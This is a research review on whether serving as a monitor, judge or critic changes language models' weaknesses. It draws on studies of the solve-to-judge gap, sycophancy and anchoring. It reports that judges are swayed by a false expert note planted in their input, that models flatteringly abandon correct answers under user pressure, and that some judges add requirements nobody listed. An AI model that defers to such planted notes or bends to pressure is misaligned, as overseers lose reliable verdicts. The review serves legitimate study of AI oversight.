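# Does an oversight role give a language model weaknesses it lacks elsewhere?

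## What overseeing models do and how a role effect can be measured

Language models answer questions, write code and, as agents with access to a computer, carry out long tasks on their own. They produce far more work than people can check, so developers use other language models to check it. An overseer is a language model that gives a verdict on another model's work, or on its own. Overseers make systematic mistakes, many of which resemble the mistakes models make in ordinary use. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user and a grader that agrees with a mistaken student seem to share a fault. The job of overseeing could make that fault worse or milder, or it could leave the fault unchanged and only expose the model to more mistaken students. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to describe the job and do some simple arithmetic.

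### Monitors, judges and critics

A monitor reads an agent's actions, and sometimes the reasoning it writes before acting, and flags or blocks harmful actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with no network access. When Codex tries to do something outside the sandbox, such as download a file, the request can go to a monitor, a separate agent that approves or denies it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this reviewer considers what the user wanted, the setting in which the agent is working, the security rules and the harm the action could do. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. Other monitors read the record afterwards. The technology news site SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI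 ran one for five months over tens of millions of internal coding sessions, and that about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system.

A judge scores an answer or picks between answers. In the simplest case, it compares an answer with a reference answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 16 small models a question, a reference answer and a "student" model's worked solution, and asked them to label the solution correct or incorrect. The best judge agreed with an automatic answer checker 89.55% of the time. Many judges work without a reference answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adopts a general scheme from an earlier survey, in which the judge reads the criteria, one or more items and, optionally, a reference, and returns a score, ranking or label, sometimes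 with an explanation or suggestions. Some newer judges also have tools. Those in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) read an agent's whole record and can run code, query databases and open the files that the agent left behind.

A critic describes the faults it finds so that a judge or a person can use them. In code review, a reviewer plays this role by commenting on a proposed change to a shared program before the change goes in. Most earlier attempts to automate code review gave the model only the diff (the list of added and removed lines), perhaps with a little surrounding code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that a model that could read and run the whole codebase caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. An overseer's performance can therefore depend a good deal on what it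 reads, even when its instructions stay the same. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so it makes sense to ask what effect the task itself has.

### Weaknesses found outside oversight

Five general weaknesses recur in research on overseers.

- Sycophancy means giving way to what a user says or seems to want, against the evidence.
- Anchoring is a drift towards a number or claim that the model saw earlier, whether or not it is informative.
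- Many models favour long or confident text over text that is shorter or more hesitant but better.
- Their choices can change when someone reorders the options.
- They sometimes obey instructions that they find in the material, such as a line on a web page that tells an agent to upload a password file.

Most of these weaknesses have also been documented outside judging. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, already moved towards an answer that someone in the prompt endorsed, and moved further for a professor than for an unreliable speaker. But they largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, while every model further trained as an assistant dropped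 its answers more often. "Sycophancy" therefore covers at least two behaviours with different origins, and a finding about one may not apply to an overseer facing the kind of pressure that produces the other.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews research that found anchoring in estimates, negotiation and decision-making. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on 30 management scenarios, each with and without a biasing element. Of the six human biases tested, only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as it shifts people's, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. The evidence is limited because there were only five scenarios per bias, but in all five anchoring scenarios the effect was smaller when the model was also instructed to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering.

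Option order affects some models less than the literature on judges might suggest. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the choices in a law-school admission test changed the answers of leading models on 0.5–6.2% of items and those of small models on 25–30%. Answers changed from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, which looks more like inconsistency than a bias toward a particular letter. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on another multiple-choice test, telling models to think step by step reduced position bias in almost all of them.

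*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists preferences for long text and for confident text among the known biases of judges, which reward an authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. It is harder to tell whether these preferences come from the oversight role, because a model can show them only when it compares or grades texts. The closest case outside oversight is probably a model that has to decide which of two conflicting web pages to believe.

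### Inheritance, exposure, susceptibility and protection

The simplest answer to the title question is that an overseer has the same weaknesses as any language model and the role adds none. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives roughly this answer, saying that using a model as an evaluator imports documented biases, including sycophancy. Chehbouni and colleagues allow for the possibility that the role adds weaknesses, since they separate limitations inherent to language models from limitations that come with using them as evaluators.

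The job could also change exposure, which is how often a model receives inputs on which it tends to err. Brown and colleagues point out that the prompt that reaches a working judge often already contains a note from an earlier reviewer or a label from a cheaper screening model. An approval monitor reads requests from an agent that needs approval to continue. When a judge's scores serve as the reward in training, the training selects answers that exploit the judge's errors. A chatbot user asking for a recipe supplies few inputs of this kind.

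Susceptibility is how likely the model is to err on a given input. A role effect is a change in susceptibility when the same model handles the same material as an overseer rather than in another role. The effect could be harmful. For instance, judges can fail on problems that they solve when asked directly. It could also be protective, and Trębacz and colleagues give a reason to hope so in their account of Auto-review. The main agent's training pushes it to finish the task and therefore to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. This is a sensible argument for the design, but to measure any protection, someone would have to give the same model the same decision in both roles.

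These answers are compatible. A role can protect a model against misleading material but also expose the model to so much of it that it makes mistakes more often than before.

### An accounting identity

The two effects can be separated on paper. Sort the inputs into types and number the types *i*. Let *p* be the share of each type that the model meets elsewhere and *q* the share it meets in the role. Let *f* be its error rate on each type elsewhere and *g* its error rate in the role. Total error is then the sum of *pf* elsewhere and the sum of *qg* in the role, and the difference between them splits exactly:

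$$\sum_i q_i g_i - \sum_i p_i f_i = \underbrace{\sum_i (q_i - p_i) f_i}_{\text{exposure}} + \underbrace{\sum_i q_i (g_i - f_i)}_{\text{role effect}}$$

When the right-hand side is multiplied out, the two *qf* terms cancel, leaving the left-hand side. Demographers have broken down differences between two rates this way since the 1950s.

An invented example shows how far the parts can diverge. Suppose a model meets two types of input, ordinary and misleading.

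| Input | Share elsewhere | Share in the role | Error elsewhere | Error in the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 70% | 4% | 4% |
| Misleading | 5% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Elsewhere the model errs on 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8% of inputs. In the role it errs on 0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 30% = 11.8%. The error rate roughly doubles because the overseer sees more misleading inputs. This exposure adds 9 points (one point less from ordinary inputs, ten more from misleading ones), while the role effect is 0.30 × (30% − 40%), a fall of 3 points. Anyone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that overseeing makes the model worse. The right remedy here is to clean up what the overseer reads, not to rewrite its instructions to make it less gullible, since it is already misled less often in the role.

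The size of each part depends partly on a convention. One could just as well weight the change in shares by the error rates in the role, and the change in error rates by the shares elsewhere. Exposure would then add 6.5 points and the role effect would remove 0.5, with the same total and signs. The role's protection removes three points when measured on the role's own mix of inputs, but only half a point on the ordinary mix, where misleading inputs are rare.

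Machine learning research uses a similar identity. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) considers a model that predicts employment from census data. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia, which supplied its training data, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower because Maryland has more people of the kinds that the model often misclassifies, or because people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of a job there. In this example the model stays the same while the world changes, whereas an overseer's behaviour changes while the correct verdict stays the same. The calculation has the same form in both cases, and the same main limit, which is that one can compare error rates only on inputs that occur in both settings. Cai and colleagues therefore compare them on a shared set of inputs and attribute poor performance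 on new or rare inputs to the change in inputs. For overseers, shared inputs are scarce. A model hardly ever receives a transcript of another agent's work, complete with its private reasoning, in ordinary conversation, so *f* has no value for such a transcript until an experimenter creates the situation.

How inputs are sorted into types also matters. If "misleading" covers both mild hints and elaborate forgeries, and the model sees more forgeries in the oversight role, its error rate on misleading inputs will rise in that role even if it handles each hint and each forgery exactly as before. The change in the mix of inputs would then be mistaken for an effect of the role.

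### Why the best test changes one thing

An experiment can avoid these problems by giving the same model the same items in two roles. The shares are then equal, the exposure term is zero, and any remaining difference in error is a role effect on those items. Estimating how often such items occur in real use requires separate data.

Holding the model fixed is necessary because susceptibility varies widely between models, in ways that are hard to predict. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews earlier work, including reports that larger or reasoning models anchor less and a report that anchoring persists in stronger GPT models. If an experimenter compared one model as a judge with another as an assistant, differences between the models could produce almost any apparent role effect.

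Yao and colleagues used a one-change test, although their models are not judges. They asked each question twice, once on its own and once with an added line such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability the model gave each option. They define the gap as the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push as the amount by which the suggestion shrinks the gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap without the added line.

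Suppose a model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 10%, a log-odds gap of about 2.1. After the suggestion, it gives them 50% and 40%, a gap of about 0.2. The suggestion reduced the gap by about 1.9, but the model keeps its answer. If it had started at 60% and 30%, a gap of 0.7, the same shift would have changed its answer. The rate of changed answers therefore depends on both how far a suggestion shifts the model and how sure the model was beforehand. If a model changes its answer less often as a judge than as an assistant, the role may have weakened the suggestion's influence, or it may have made the model surer of its initial answer. Both are role effects, but they need different explanations.

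An experiment can change only one thing and still not test the effect of the role. Brown and colleagues had four models judge agents' work on five sets of tasks, three times without any note, and took the majority verdict. They then repeated the procedure with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This false note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, even though the judges had tools to check the facts. In 67–75% of these harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note. This is strong evidence that judges are susceptible to such notes, but it does not establish that judging makes them susceptible, because the models were judging in every condition. Testing that would require giving the same model the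 same record and note in another job, such as continuing the agent's task, and scoring whether it acts on the false claim.

Studies that test more judge biases have the same gap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests nine, including position, length and authority, on fifteen judges of two kinds. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) covers seven, with 500 samples for each. Its authority-bias samples add fabricated citations and scholarly jargon to incorrect answers. Such tests estimate *g*, the error rate in the role, on inputs that researchers have deliberately made misleading. They don't estimate *f*, so it can't be subtracted from *g*. They also don't measure *q*, because the share of doctored answers in a test set doesn't show how common such answers are in use.

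Taking *f* from another study does not help much. Kraishan measures anchoring as a shift along a scale of options, while Brown and colleagues count overturned verdicts, and the two studies tested different models on different material, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless.

Even a well-matched experiment has to change some words in the prompt to change the role. "Grade this answer" and "answer this question" assign different jobs, but they may also call for replies of different length or form. Good designs keep the reply format, the tools and the order of the material the same, and try several wordings of each role.

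### Missed faults, false alarms and AUROC

So far, "error" has covered two mistakes with very different consequences. A missed fault occurs when an overseer accepts bad work, and a false alarm occurs when it rejects or flags good work. Papers often call these mistakes false positives and false negatives, but they differ on which is which. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) treats an acceptance as a "positive", so its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which are missed faults. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the label 1 for a failure, so its false-positive rate is the share of good responses that the judge marks as failures, which are false alarms. A false-positive rate of 2% could therefore mean that a judge accepts 2% of bad work or that it rejects 2% of good work.

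Overseers differ widely in which mistake they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gathers figures for models that verify mathematical answers. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another, tested on a set where the researchers had introduced the errors themselves, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Exposure can also change how often a judge errs, even when the judge itself stays the same. If the verifier with the 33.6% and 16.2% rates marked a batch in which nine answers in ten were correct, it would err on about 18% of them. If only one in ten were correct, it would err on about 32%. When about two thirds are correct, its missed faults and false alarms cancel, so the share of answers it passes equals the share that deserve to pass, even though it misjudges about 22% of the individual answers.

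Whether a missed error or a false alarm is worse depends on the job. For their code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues accepted some more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that raises too many. For the automatic checks they use while training a code-writing model, they would rather have false alarms than missed bugs. A role can therefore change both error rates by making a model stricter or more lenient, without changing how well it tells good work from bad.

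When an overseer scores items, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random good item scores higher than a random bad one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on how strict the overseer is. Medical statisticians use the same measure for diagnostic tests; *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it as the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random healthy person.

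Suppose a judge gives three good answers scores of 9, 7 and 4, and two bad answers scores of 6 and 3. Of the six possible pairs of a good and a bad answer, five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the judge accepts everything above 5, it misses one of the two bad answers and raises a false alarm on one of the three good ones. If a stricter instruction raises the threshold to 8, the judge catches both bad answers but rejects two good ones. The AUROC is still 0.83. A role that lowers the AUROC has made the model worse at ranking answers, but a role can also change the threshold without affecting the AUROC.

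A monitor usually scores suspicion, so the bad item should score higher instead. AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. If a monitor's owners can review only one action in a hundred, it operates at a single, very strict threshold, where two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently.

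## Judging answers to problems the model can solve

Language models do not reliably judge answers to problems they can solve, although they could give the right verdict nearly every time by working out their own answer and comparing the two. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models understand less than we would expect of a person who could produce equally good work. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gave an example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and misjudged the same answer. By contrast, *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models verify facts better than they generate them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training.

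If a model solves a problem and then judges answers to it badly, the oversight role may be the cause, but there are other explanations to rule out first.

### The solve-to-judge gap

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured this directly. They tested twelve models with 7 or 32 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), which is small by the standards of commercial models. Four were general-purpose models and eight were specialised judges. Each model solved problems from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and GPQA (hard science questions). It then saw the same problems with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and picked the better one. Let *s* = 1 mean that the model solved the problem and *j* = 0 that it picked the wrong answer. The solve-to-judge gap is

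$$P(j = 0 \mid s = 1),$$

the probability of a wrong judgment given a correct solution.

In one problem, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on *y* = *f*(*x*). Substituting gives 7 = 3*f*(8) + 1, so *f*(8) = 2 and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, solved this correctly. As a judge, it chose a solution that ended in 4 over the correct one, and wrote that the point (8, 2) in the correct solution did not follow from the steps.

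Sun and colleagues give the range of the gap as 14.9% to 35.2%, but the model averages in their appendix run from 13.9% to 37.3%, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the highest. A judge that ignored its own solution and guessed between the two answers would err half the time, so 37.3% is closer to guessing than to perfect use of the solution. If a judge used its solution on some problems and guessed on the rest, an error rate of 37.3% would mean that it used the solution only about a quarter of the time, and 13.9% would mean about 72% of the time.

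Having solved a problem did not seem to help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge answers to it on MATH. The model misjudged 33.7% of the problems it had solved and about 32% of those it had failed to solve. The paper does not report how often judges err on problems they failed to solve, but the rate can be calculated from its other figures. Here, the model solved 66% of the problems and misjudged 33.2% overall. The table compares this model with RM-R1 32B, a larger judge that other researchers had trained to reason before giving a verdict.

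| Judge | Test | Problems solved | Error on solved problems | Error on unsolved problems | Error with correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 66.0% | 33.7% | about 32% | 5.9% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 52.7% | 33.7% | about 43% | 21.7% |
| | GPQA | 32.0% | 44.5% | about 51% | 24.8% |
| RM-R1 32B | MATH | 87.5% | 4.7% | about 13% | 2.0% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 82.8% | 12.7% | about 42% | 3.1% |
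| | GPQA | 72.1% | 24.1% | about 52% | 5.3% |

Whether the small model had solved a problem made little difference to its verdict, and on MATH it made none. The larger judge did much better on the problems it had solved. Its gap on MATH is under 5%, not far above the 2% error rate when the prompt contains the correct answer. The gap is therefore far from a fixed consequence of judging.

### The diagnosis and the remedy

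Sun and colleagues' explanation, given in their introduction, is that models solve problems less well when the task is evaluation. They don't report how often a judge's own working goes wrong, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from giving judges the correct answer, which they say brings all models to about 95% judging accuracy. The 32B models did reach 93–97%, but the 7B models reached only 83–92%. On MATH, the correct answer removed most of the small model's errors, which suggests that it mainly lacked a solution while judging. On the multiple-choice tests, it still misjudged more than a fifth of the pairs even when given the answer, and poor solving can't explain those errors.

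The remedy was to prompt the judge to write its own solution before looking for faults in the candidates, and to train it on both steps. The model earns half a point for a correct solution and half a point for a correct verdict. For tasks with no single right answer, such as creative writing, a separate scoring model instead checks whether the judge's own attempt is closer in quality to the better candidate. After training on 20,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. The paper reports this as a 16.2% reduction, but that figure is in percentage points; the relative reduction is about 43%.

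Rewarding only correct verdicts, the usual method, reduced the gap to 30.4%. Rewarding only correct solutions widened it to 44.5%. That reward should have helped if poor solving were the only problem, so the model apparently also has to learn to base its verdict on its solution. Similarly, judges in debate experiments sometimes fail to check a critic's claim even when they could.

### Lucky solutions and unequal prompts

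One correct attempt does not prove that a model can reliably solve a problem. Sun and colleagues sampled their models' replies with some randomness, so a model could solve a problem once and fail the next time. Suppose a model always solves 40 problems out of 100 and has a one-in-three chance on each of the other 60. On its first attempt it solves about 60, 20 of them by luck. If it tries those 60 again, it will fail on about 13, or 22%, even without being asked to judge anything. A judge that solved each problem again would err on about 11% of the "solved" problems if it guessed after each failed attempt, and on up to 22% if it instead picked a candidate answer with the same mistake.

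The gap should therefore be compared with how often a second attempt at the same problem fails, but the paper doesn't report that rate. Luck probably matters most on GPQA, where each question has four options. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 32% of these questions correctly, and random guessing would get 25%, so many of its correct answers may have been guesses. MATH asks for a number or expression, which is much harder to guess, so the small model's gap of 33.7% on MATH is better evidence of a real weakness.

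The two roles also had different inputs and instructions. The solver saw only the question, while the judge also saw two worked answers, one of them wrong and possibly persuasive. The judging prompt for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct listed helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria alongside accuracy, and required the model to start with a short explanation comparing the answers. A model that solves a problem step by step but gives only a short explanation when judging does less reasoning as a judge. This may be why DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes out long reasoning in both roles, had a gap of 16.0%, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a gap of 29.0%. Isolating the effect of the role would require showing the solver the same two answers, labelled "earlier attempts", and asking it for its own solution.

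### When the judge has its own answer to hand

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems. Eleven models from 2024 and early 2025, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B, marked single answers correct or incorrect on 21 tasks. On the mathematics and multiple-choice tasks, the prompt told them to solve the question first and to consider only correctness. Across datasets, models that solved more also tended to judge better, and Lin and colleagues did not see the drop from solving to judging that other researchers had reported. They suggest that a simple correct-or-incorrect verdict may be an easier task.

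This is weak evidence against the solve-to-judge gap, because solving was scored by accuracy and judging by F1, and the two scores aren't comparable. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. If 60% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.75 on F1 without checking anything. These judges did accept too many answers. On average, the share they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, depending on the judge.

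The results for individual questions look much more like those of Sun and colleagues. Judges find it easier to assess correct answers accurately than incorrect ones, so Lin and colleagues held the correctness of the answer constant and measured the correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it well. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset in their main results, and never above 0.5.

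The judges' main weakness was missing wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, when a judge had answered a question correctly and the other model had answered it wrongly, F1 scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.75. If F1 counts a rejection as a positive, the judges caught only about 30–60% of the wrong answers. The judges were generally stronger than the models whose work they read. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make errors that are harder to spot, so a judge might well miss more when reading the work of equally strong models.

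Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. On the same set of wrong answers, F1 rose to between 0.78 and 0.97, and across the 33 combinations the correlation between solving and judging rose by about 0.35 on average. So the judges could use a correct solution when they had one, but often failed to produce or apply it while reading the answer they were judging, even though the prompt told them to solve the question first. Luck is still a possible explanation, because the references included answers that a judge had got right by chance and might not have reached again.

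When a judge uses its own answer as a reference and that answer is wrong, it marks down correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved judging only for models that could solve more than about half of the questions.

### Judging language and producing it

In both of these studies, models misjudged some answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared models as "speakers" that produce language and "listeners" that judge it, and often found that they judged better than they produced. One task used questions that contain a false assumption. On one set of these, the small model Mistral-7B challenged the assumption in only 2% of its answers, but as a judge it correctly classified over 30% of answers as accepting or rejecting it. However, the judging prompt stated the false assumption outright, while the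 answering prompt gave no warning. This extra information made judging easier, so the role alone may not have helped.

In another of their tasks, choosing and judging were more evenly matched. Models either chose between two words, such as "a" and "the", in a context where one would sound odd ("a sun" for our own sun), or judged whether a finished sentence was appropriate. Many models, mostly smaller ones, judged better than they chose. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time, but scored 14 and 18 points lower as judges. Since they "solved" every item, these are in effect solve-to-judge gaps of 14% and 18%. Lucky guesses can hardly explain the gaps, because a model guessing between two words would get about half of the items wrong.

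This is probably the clearest sign of a judging gap in the more recent models, but it may come from a difference in strictness. A speaker only has to prefer "the" to "a", while a listener has to decide whether "a" is bad enough to reject. A model could correctly rank the sentence with "the" higher and still accept both.

Sieker and Zarrieß also tested deductive reasoning, where GPT-4.1 completed a conclusion correctly 28 percentage points more often than it judged one correctly, and GPT-5 was near perfect at both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to judge very badly, but only 5% of its replies were in a readable format, so its score is weak evidence of how well it reasons. The link between judging an item correctly and completing it correctly also varied by task. In deduction, GPT-4o correctly completed 92% of the items it had judged correctly and 14% of those it had misjudged. The pattern reversed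 in the word-choice task, where it correctly completed 64% of the items it had judged correctly and 100% of those it had misjudged.

### Noticing what an answer leaves out

A judge's overall accuracy can also hide a weakness at spotting one kind of fault. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had GPT-4o write a flawed version of each of 2,092 correct answers. Some versions contained an invented fact, reversed logic or an overclaim. Others left out an essential qualification, such as a medical contraindication or a legal exception. Seven judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then chose between the correct and flawed answers, seeing each pair in both orders.

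Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall, with 97% accuracy, but it came last on omissions. It picked the complete answer 86% of the time, compared with 92–95% for the other six. It came last again on 200 items whose flawed versions it had written. On two smaller sets of hard items it beat only one other judge, but these sets had 39 and 30 omissions, too few to rank the judges with any confidence.

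The weak judges may have done well on omissions because they preferred longer answers, since removing a qualification usually makes an answer a little shorter. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge overall, scored 95% on omissions. But when Li and colleagues padded the flawed answers to about twice their length, it judged only 51% of items correctly both before and after the padding, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the seven judges, those that resisted padding better tended to do worse on omissions (rank correlation −0.75). Li and colleagues did not ask the judges to answer the questions themselves, so we don't know whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have included the missing qualifications in its own answers.

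In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested four small models (2 to 26 billion parameters) as both solvers and judges. When answering word problems, the models usually noticed that a needed fact was missing, but less often when the question supplied an invented number they could calculate with. As judges, they passed 78–99% of worked solutions from which Madiraju had deleted a required step. The largest judge rejected 29% of solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a missing step.

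The two tests used different material, so they don't show that judging reverses what a model notices. A problem that lacks a needed fact has no answer, but a reader can often fill in a step missing from a solution. The judges had to say whether the answer followed, and they may have been right to pass many of the solutions.

### Newer judges

The most capable models in the paired tests of solving and judging described here are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the others are much weaker. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on a different task, checking agents' work against a list of requirements. These judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, which leads to missed faults, and sometimes added requirements that were not on the list, which leads to false alarms.

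On average, the judges' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The overlap should be higher if the errors came mainly from items that are hard for any model. In coding, GPT-5.4 was the strictest judge and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. The judges didn't do the agents' tasks themselves, so the test can't show whether they misjudged work they could have done correctly.

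## Hearing the same argument as a judge and as a conversation partner

Models misjudge many answers to questions they can solve, but judging can also make them harder to mislead. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that most models gave up correct answers less often when they judged a contrary argument than when a user made the same argument in conversation. This is the clearest sign so far of that benefit, although the two settings differed in more than the model's role.

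### The same argument in two settings

Eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and three versions of Llama, answered multiple-choice questions and wrote out their reasoning. There were 300 questions from each of five datasets, which covered common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Kim and Khashabi then paired each model's answer with a contrary answer from another model, which gave about 3,570 disagreements. The first model was right in a little under half of them, and the other model in the rest. The contrary argument was another model's attempt at the question, unlike the case an assigned advocate makes for its side or the reasoning a monitored agent writes about its own actions.

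In the conversation, the model's own answer was its first reply. The user's next message contained the other model's full reasoning and asked for a final answer. As a judge, the model received the question and both answers in a single message and decided which answer was correct. The prompt did not mention that one of the answers was the model's own.

On average, the models adopted the contrary answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% of the time as judges. The table separates the cases where this was a mistake from those where it was a correction.

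| Model | Gave up a correct answer: conversation | Gave up a correct answer: judge | Accepted a correction: conversation | Accepted a correction: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
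| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight models gave up fewer correct answers as judges than as conversation partners, and the drop was statistically significant for all except DeepSeek V3. Llama-3.3-70B, which gave way most often in conversation, improved the most. But GPT-4o-mini gave up significantly more correct answers as a judge. Kim and Khashabi don't explain this exception, so a developer can't assume that a particular model will do better as a judge.

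The judges also accepted fewer corrections, so much of the protection is a general reluctance to switch answers. The models also became slightly better at telling when to switch, since the gap between corrections accepted and correct answers given up grew from 21.1 points in conversation to 24.6 points as judges. If a model is initially right in half of the disagreements, these averages imply that it ends up with the right answer about 61% of the time in conversation and 62% as a judge.

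The benefit of the judge role is much larger for a model that is usually right. If the model starts out right in 80% of disagreements, then at the same rates it ends up with the right answer about 57% of the time in conversation and 66% as a judge. If it starts out right in only 20%, it ends up right more often in conversation, about 64% of the time compared with 58% as a judge.

### A bare assertion from a user

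When Kim and Khashabi removed half of the sentences from the contrary reasoning in the user's message, the models adopted its answer 43.3% of the time, about as often as the judges who read all of it. When they left only the answer, in the same formal wording, the rate fell to 24.1%. The quality of the reasoning mattered too. For a sample of 319 full rebuttals, another model graded each rebuttal and the original model's own argument on a 25-point scale. Rebuttals that persuaded the original model to switch scored an average of 0.9 points higher than its own argument, while those that did not scored an average of 2.6 points lower.

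The most successful message contained no reasoning. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", or whichever letter the other model had chosen, the models adopted that answer 84.5% of the time. They gave up 75.7% of their correct answers this way. When the user wrote the milder "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", the models adopted the suggested answer 53.8% of the time.

The formal and the assertive message both supplied just a letter, but their success rates differed by 60 points, far more than the 12.5 points between conversation and judging. Tone is one possible reason, but the formal message also told the model to consider its earlier analysis and reply with only a letter, while the assertive one left the reply open. "Should be" may also read like a correction from someone who has the answer key. Because the judges always saw full reasoning on both sides, we don't know how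 often a bare assertion would have persuaded them.

### What changed along with the role

Both settings used the same disagreements, so a difference in exposure can't explain the result. But Kim and Khashabi changed several features of the prompt along with the role.

One difference is the order and turn structure. In conversation, the contrary argument arrives alone, in the latest message, after the model has given its answer. The judge reads the two answers together, apparently with its own first, and Kim and Khashabi don't report swapping them. A judge that favoured whichever answer came first would seem to resist the contrary argument, and one that favoured the second would seem easily swayed. Such a preference could produce GPT-4o-mini's result even if the model didn't treat users differently.

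Small differences in wording can reverse the result of comparisons like this one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) re-examines SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark that compares objections made at different times. Some objections named a specific wrong answer and others didn't, and that difference alone changed how often models followed them by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When it was removed, the effect of timing reversed in three of five runs. Kim and Khashabi's main comparison avoids this particular problem because the contrary argument and its answer were the same in both settings. But the instructions still differed, since the user asked the model to assess the contrary reasoning, while the model was told to analyse both sides when judging.

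The judges also had more space to reason, since they wrote an analysis before their verdict, while the models in conversation had to answer the full rebuttal with a single letter. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested the effect of reply length by telling four small models that their answer seemed wrong and asking whether they were sure. When replies were limited to 96 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and gave up 8.4% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and gave up 13.6%. In all four of Lee's comparisons, longer replies increased corrections, by 6 to 31 points, and never reduced the loss of correct answers by more than 0.4 points.

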